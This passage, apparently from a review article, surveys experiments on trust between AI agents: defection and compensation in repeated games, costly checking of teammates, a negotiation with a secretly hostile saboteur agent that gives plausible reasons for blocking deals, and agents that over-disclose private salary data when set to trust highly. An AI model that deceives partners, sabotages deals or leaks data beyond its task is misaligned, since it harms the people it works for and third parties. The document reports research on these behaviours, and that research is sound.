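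The agents also hadn't agreed to cooperate, and one that refused to apologise owed nothing, so the experiment has no equivalent of the breach payment and doesn't test the model's upper limit. It does test the model's assumptions that honest players cooperate after paying and forgive after being paid. GPT-5.5's agents did both. Mistral's agents paid every time, but 40% of them defected again, and all but one of their partners defected too.

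An agreement enforced by software could require the victim to forgive the offender after being paid, so the victim couldn't accept the payment and still retaliate. For example, a mediator acting for both agents could keep cooperating on the victim's behalf once the offender had paid. The victim would depend on the payment being large enough, since it could no longer protect itself by retaliating.

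Pairs of different models may have problems that Ufeoshi and colleagues could not observe. In the experiment with compensation, GPT-5.5 agents cooperated in 58 of 60 cases after their partner had exploited them. That works well between copies of GPT-5.5, which also cooperate after apologising. But if an agent saves 2 points by defecting, gives its partner 1 point in compensation and then defects again, it would profit in every round from a partner that forgives so readily.

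## Information and trust after a failure

Before agent A resumes cooperation with agent B, which sent it a bad file, A needs to know whether B can send a clean one and whether B intends to. A can draw on B's record, checks that A pays for, and what B says. If the bad file came from a fault, A can keep checking until the fault is gone. If B sent it to save money, later clean files are weaker evidence of its intentions, because B may be rebuilding its reputation in order to betray A again. Agents that can disclose their records on agreed conditions might settle the question directly, but most have to infer the answer.

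### When to stop checking

Suppose that relying on a bad file costs A 2, and that A can pay 0.3 for a check that always catches a bad file in time. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of a bad file is above 0.3/2, or 15%. A simple way to estimate that chance from the record is

(bad files + 1) / (all files + 2)

With no record, A's estimate of the chance that B's next file is bad is 1/2. After five clean files it falls to 1/7, so A stops checking. If B's first file is bad, B has to send eleven clean ones before the estimate falls below 15%. A bad start can therefore delay trust for a long time, even if A gives good and bad files equal weight.

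The formula assumes that B has a fixed failure rate, which suits a fault better than a betrayal. After thirty clean files and one betrayal, the estimate is 2/33, or 6%, which is too low for A to start checking again. If B knew that A used this formula, B could send bad files almost 15% of the time without triggering a check.

### A game of costly checks

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured how much language models will pay to check a teammate. Four agents try to escape from a room by entering a password with four parts. Each agent knows one arithmetic puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password. For the other puzzles it sees only which agents have endorsed an answer, not the answer itself. In each round an agent has three options:

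- Pass: do nothing.
- Check: pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it.
- Volunteer: enter a full password. If it is right, every surviving agent escapes. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies.

If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins, and its score is the number it has left if it escapes.

Three of the agents ran on the same model, and a script controlled the fourth. Nobody told the agents when the scripted partner gave a wrong answer, but they could infer it if someone who checked the partner's puzzle got a different result, or if a volunteer died. The agents carried a written summary of their experience from one game to the next.

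Some models check a lot whoever their partner is. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game, and the share of them aimed at the scripted partner, in games where the partner's answer was right:

| | Checks, no memory | Checks, reliable partner | Checks, one failure in game 1 | Share aimed at partner, no memory | Share aimed at partner, one failure in game 1 |
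|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

With a reliable partner, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini's drop was small, and Chen's accounts differ on whether it was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how much it checked.

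After a partner failed once in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed many more of their checks at that partner. Opus checked more than it did with a reliable partner, but spread its checks over the whole team. Sonnet's averages barely differ from those with a reliable partner, so a single early failure seems to have had little lasting effect on it. When the partner failed in games 4 and 5, after three good games, Opus's average rose from 1.3 checks to 2.5 and Sonnet's from 2.2 to 2.9.

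The models regained trust more slowly than they first formed it. They came to trust a partner with a clean record within a few games, but after an early failure most of them had not returned to their lowest level of checking by the end of the eleven games. Chen compares this to the way bad impressions outweigh good ones in people. But the formula above, which has no such bias, also predicts a slow recovery.

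The timing of two failures also mattered, which is harder to explain by the number of failures alone. When the scripted partner, D, failed in games 1 and 2, Opus aimed 53% of its later checks at D and Sonnet 57%. When D failed in games 1 and 5, the shares were 37% and 24%, even though one failure was more recent. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases. The agents remembered earlier games only through their summaries, and Chen suggests that two adjacent failures are easier to summarise as "D is unreliable". The figures also show that the Claude models single out a culprit once the evidence is strong enough.

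A good early record affected the models differently. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at a partner that had failed in games 4 and 5, and 55% at one that had failed in games 1 and 2. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead aimed a larger share of their checks at the partner that had been reliable at first. These comparisons rest on ten runs per model and failure schedule.

The scripted partner's failures were scheduled errors, not betrayals for its own gain, so the experiment shows more about how models judge reliability than about how they judge motive. An agent that had betrayed its teammates might behave well only while they kept checking.

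### Knowing who is blocking the deal

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied a partner with a hostile motive. Five agents, each representing an organisation, negotiated five issues in a project, with four options for each issue. Each game lasted up to 15 rounds. In each round, one agent proposed a complete deal and the others voted. A deal needed four of the five votes, including the proposer's. Each of the four honest agents had a private minimum below which it preferred no deal, and every game had deals that met all four minimums. The fifth agent secretly wanted no deal, but gave plausible reasons for its votes. The same five agents played 20 games together.

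After each game, the agents gave one another trust scores from 0 to 1 and carried only these scores into the next game. Sarker and colleagues compared three scoring methods. In the first, the model counted good and bad observations, and a formula like the one above turned the counts into a score, giving less weight to older evidence. In the second, the model followed a rubric of five measures, and in the third it used its own criteria. The researchers focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning switched on, because the other models either reached agreement more than 94% of the time without any scores or often accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal.

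The agents soon identified the saboteur. In groups with two hard bargainers, who hold out for more than their minimum, between 82.5% and 100% of assessments gave the saboteur the lowest score by the fifth game. But scores alone did not significantly raise the rate of agreement in any group.

The researchers then gave Grok agents the same scores again, this time with instructions on how to use them when proposing and voting. The table shows how often groups with one hard bargainer reached a deal:

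| Scoring method | Scores only | Same scores, with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Counting formula | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

Without scores, these groups reached a deal 45.5% of the time. With instructions and random scores, they did so 55.5% of the time, which was not a statistically clear improvement. The agents therefore needed both accurate scores and instructions. In groups with two hard bargainers, the same instructions added 3.5 to 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The instructions made no clear difference for Gemini, which produced the most accurate scores but often did not use them.

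The voting rule explains why identifying the saboteur wasn't enough. A deal needs four votes and the saboteur will refuse, so it fails if one honest agent also refuses. An agent that has identified the saboteur should therefore realise that its vote is decisive. When Gemini had trust scores and the group included two hard bargainers, about 90% of failed games included a deal that would have satisfied every honest agent, but that the saboteur and one hard bargainer rejected. Across both models, the hard bargainers who rejected these deals usually knew who the saboteur was, but recognised that their vote was decisive in only 0.8% of cases. Some reasoned that the deal would fail anyway because the saboteur would refuse.

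The scores could also lead agents to treat a demanding partner as hostile. When Gemini used the rubric and voted on a proposal from an agent it distrusted, that agent was usually an honest hard bargainer. The saboteur never reformed, so the experiment shows how well the others cooperated despite it but does not test whether they would have accepted it back. Tewolde and colleagues had also found that more information about partners did not necessarily increase cooperation.

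### Paying for the right information

In *CoopEval* and the negotiation experiment, what an agent should have done with its information is hard to determine exactly. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) uses 324 scenarios in which the best action can be calculated. In each one, a model works with partners who sometimes fail, and makes three decisions in a row about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or do without it. The prompt states the costs and the rules that govern the partners' performance. The best action has the lowest expected total cost over the remaining decisions, including the value of anything the model would learn.

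The table shows how often seven models chose the best action. The last column covers 15 scenarios in which the best first step costs slightly more at once but gives the model useful information about a partner:

| | Best action | Best action in all three decisions | Chose to learn, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 12 |
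| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 0 |

A common mistake was to respond to a failure in the right direction but too strongly. In one scenario, the best choice is an ordinary contract after a partner's success and a contract that rewards performance after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guarantee after a failure.

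Models also bought tests they did not need. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test a partner, Sonnet bought a test in 29 and Gemini in 26. In one of these scenarios, a test costs 0.30 and reduces later losses by only 0.046. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision. Haiku also made the opposite error, skipping a worthwhile test in 8 of 42 scenarios.

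An agent can also learn about a partner by working with it. In one scenario, a model can follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both costs slightly less at first (1.837 compared with 1.860), but the model then learns only that at least one route worked, not which adviser was right. Over three decisions, following one adviser has the lower expected cost, at 8.681 compared with 9.282 for starting with both routes. Sonnet and Haiku reserved both. Yet in seven similar scenarios that offered the same kind of information as a separate audit, Sonnet bought the audit every time.

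After a betrayal, the least risky way to find out whether a partner has changed may be to trust it with a small task and observe the result.

Better estimates of a partner's reliability did not solve the problem. When Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities in 24 of the scenarios, Haiku corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones. Sarker and colleagues' agents also had good estimates but failed to act on them. The benchmark is easier than most real dealings in one respect, because its rules describe how partners behave, whereas an agent recovering from a betrayal usually has to guess.

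### Excuses and mistakes

When actions sometimes go wrong, a partner can send a message explaining that it did not intend what happened, but a partner that cheated deliberately can send the same message.

Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, tested such messages on 312 people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, and one action in eight was switched to its opposite. Some players also had to send a message stating which action they had chosen. The message always arrived unchanged, but players could lie in it.

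| | First-round cooperation without messages | First-round cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of cooperation twice its cost | 47% | 60% |
| Benefit of cooperation 1.5 times its cost | 39% | 28% |

The game in the first row has the same ratio of benefit to cost as the dataset dilemma. In that game, simple strategies that punish defection can sustain cooperation despite the errors, so players had some reason to cooperate if others did. In the game with the lower benefit, such strategies could not sustain cooperation when players did not know each other's intentions. Messages seem to have reduced cooperation in that game, though the result was only marginally significant. Arechar and colleagues suggest that messages help when players already have a self-interested reason to cooperate and may otherwise make them more suspicious.

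In the game with the higher benefit, 78% of messages matched the player's choice, but most excuses were false. When a player's action came out as defection and the message claimed the player had chosen to cooperate, only 24% of cases were real accidents. The reported figures imply that about 10% of all defections in that game were accidental, so defections with an excuse were more likely to be accidents than defections overall.

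Players in the same game used the partner's record to judge its excuse. If the partner had cooperated and said so in the round before, they cooperated after 52% of such excuses. If it had defected and given the same excuse in that round, they cooperated after only 16%. When a partner that had cooperated the round before admitted a deliberate defection, players cooperated 29% of the time. An excuse therefore had some effect, but much less when it was repeated.

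### A lapse or a lie

Deception can make the damage to trust last longer. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) gave volunteers $6 in each round of a trust game. A volunteer could keep the money or pass it to a partner, who received triple the amount, $18, and decided how much to return. The researchers controlled the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Half the volunteers also received messages before the first two rounds in which the partner falsely said it would return a substantial amount, so they experienced a betrayal rather than only a defection.

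After the second round, some volunteers received a promise to do better, an apology, or both. The apology admitted fault and expressed regret but offered no money, unlike the apology payments in the evolutionary model. When volunteers had not been deceived, consistently fair returns could restore their trust, and a promise made the recovery significantly faster. Deceived volunteers never fully recovered their trust, even after a promise, an apology, and a series of fair returns. The earlier lies also made the promise less effective.

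The deceived volunteers had learned about the partner's motives as well as its actions. The lie made it harder to see the missing money as a misunderstanding and gave them less reason to believe the next message. Chen's scripted partner made no promises, so that experiment can't show whether language models also distinguish between failures with and without a lie. Models' statements about trust may not answer that question either, since Llama agents in the promise experiments cooperated while giving each other trust ratings close to the minimum.

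An apology may confirm that the offender was dishonest. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology earned more trust than a denial if the accusation was of incompetence, but less if it was of dishonesty. They also cite evidence that binding contracts can hinder trust, because people attribute a partner's good behaviour to the contract. Two agents that resume cooperation under an enforced contract may likewise learn little about what either would do without one.

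### Too much trust and too little

An agent that trusts too easily can harm people outside the relationship. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had one agent ask another for information, such as the total payroll of a project team. The second agent was supposed to disclose only what the task required, which in this example was the total without individual salaries. The researchers set its trust in the first agent to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. From the lowest to the highest trust level, the rate of excessive disclosure rose from 5% to 41% for a GPT model and from 5% to 71% for Llama 3 8B.

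Part of this increase was built into the experiment, because the trust setting also controlled how strictly the agent guarded its data and how much detail it gave. Xu and colleagues report that trust also made the agents more successful at their tasks, but this benefit is less certain because the success rates they quote for Llama match its rates of excessive disclosure. Dividing the sensitive information among several agents reduced Llama's rate of excessive disclosure at the highest trust level from 71% to 38%, and a supervising agent reduced it to 36%.

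The danger grows when many agents trust the same source. Suppose that ten agents use B's files, and that each agent loses 2 from a bad file and gives up 0.3 to check a file. An agent deciding alone stops checking once the chance of a bad file falls below 15%. But the group loses 20 in total from a bad file, so one shared check is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 1.5%. Sensible individual decisions can therefore leave the group with too little protection, and a compromised B could mislead all ten agents. If they appoint one agent to do the checking, they all have to trust that agent instead. Xu and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit such chains of trust, but they tested only pairs of agents.

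Too little trust also leads to worse results. In Chen's game, GPT-5.1 scored highest on every schedule, with 3.8 coins per agent when the partner was reliable and 2.6 when it failed three times in a row at the start. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which kept checking everyone, never averaged more than 1.2. On the schedules with failures, only 44% of its agents survived, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. The ranking of the models between these two changed as conditions worsened. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched GPT-5.1 with a reliable partner but fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the partner failed in the first two games.

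Indecision caused 99% of deaths among Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents, because the game eliminated someone at random when nobody volunteered. Wrong passwords caused the other 1%. The harm from suspicion therefore depended heavily on a rule that punished every round of delay. Without that rule, the model that trusted least might have been the safest.
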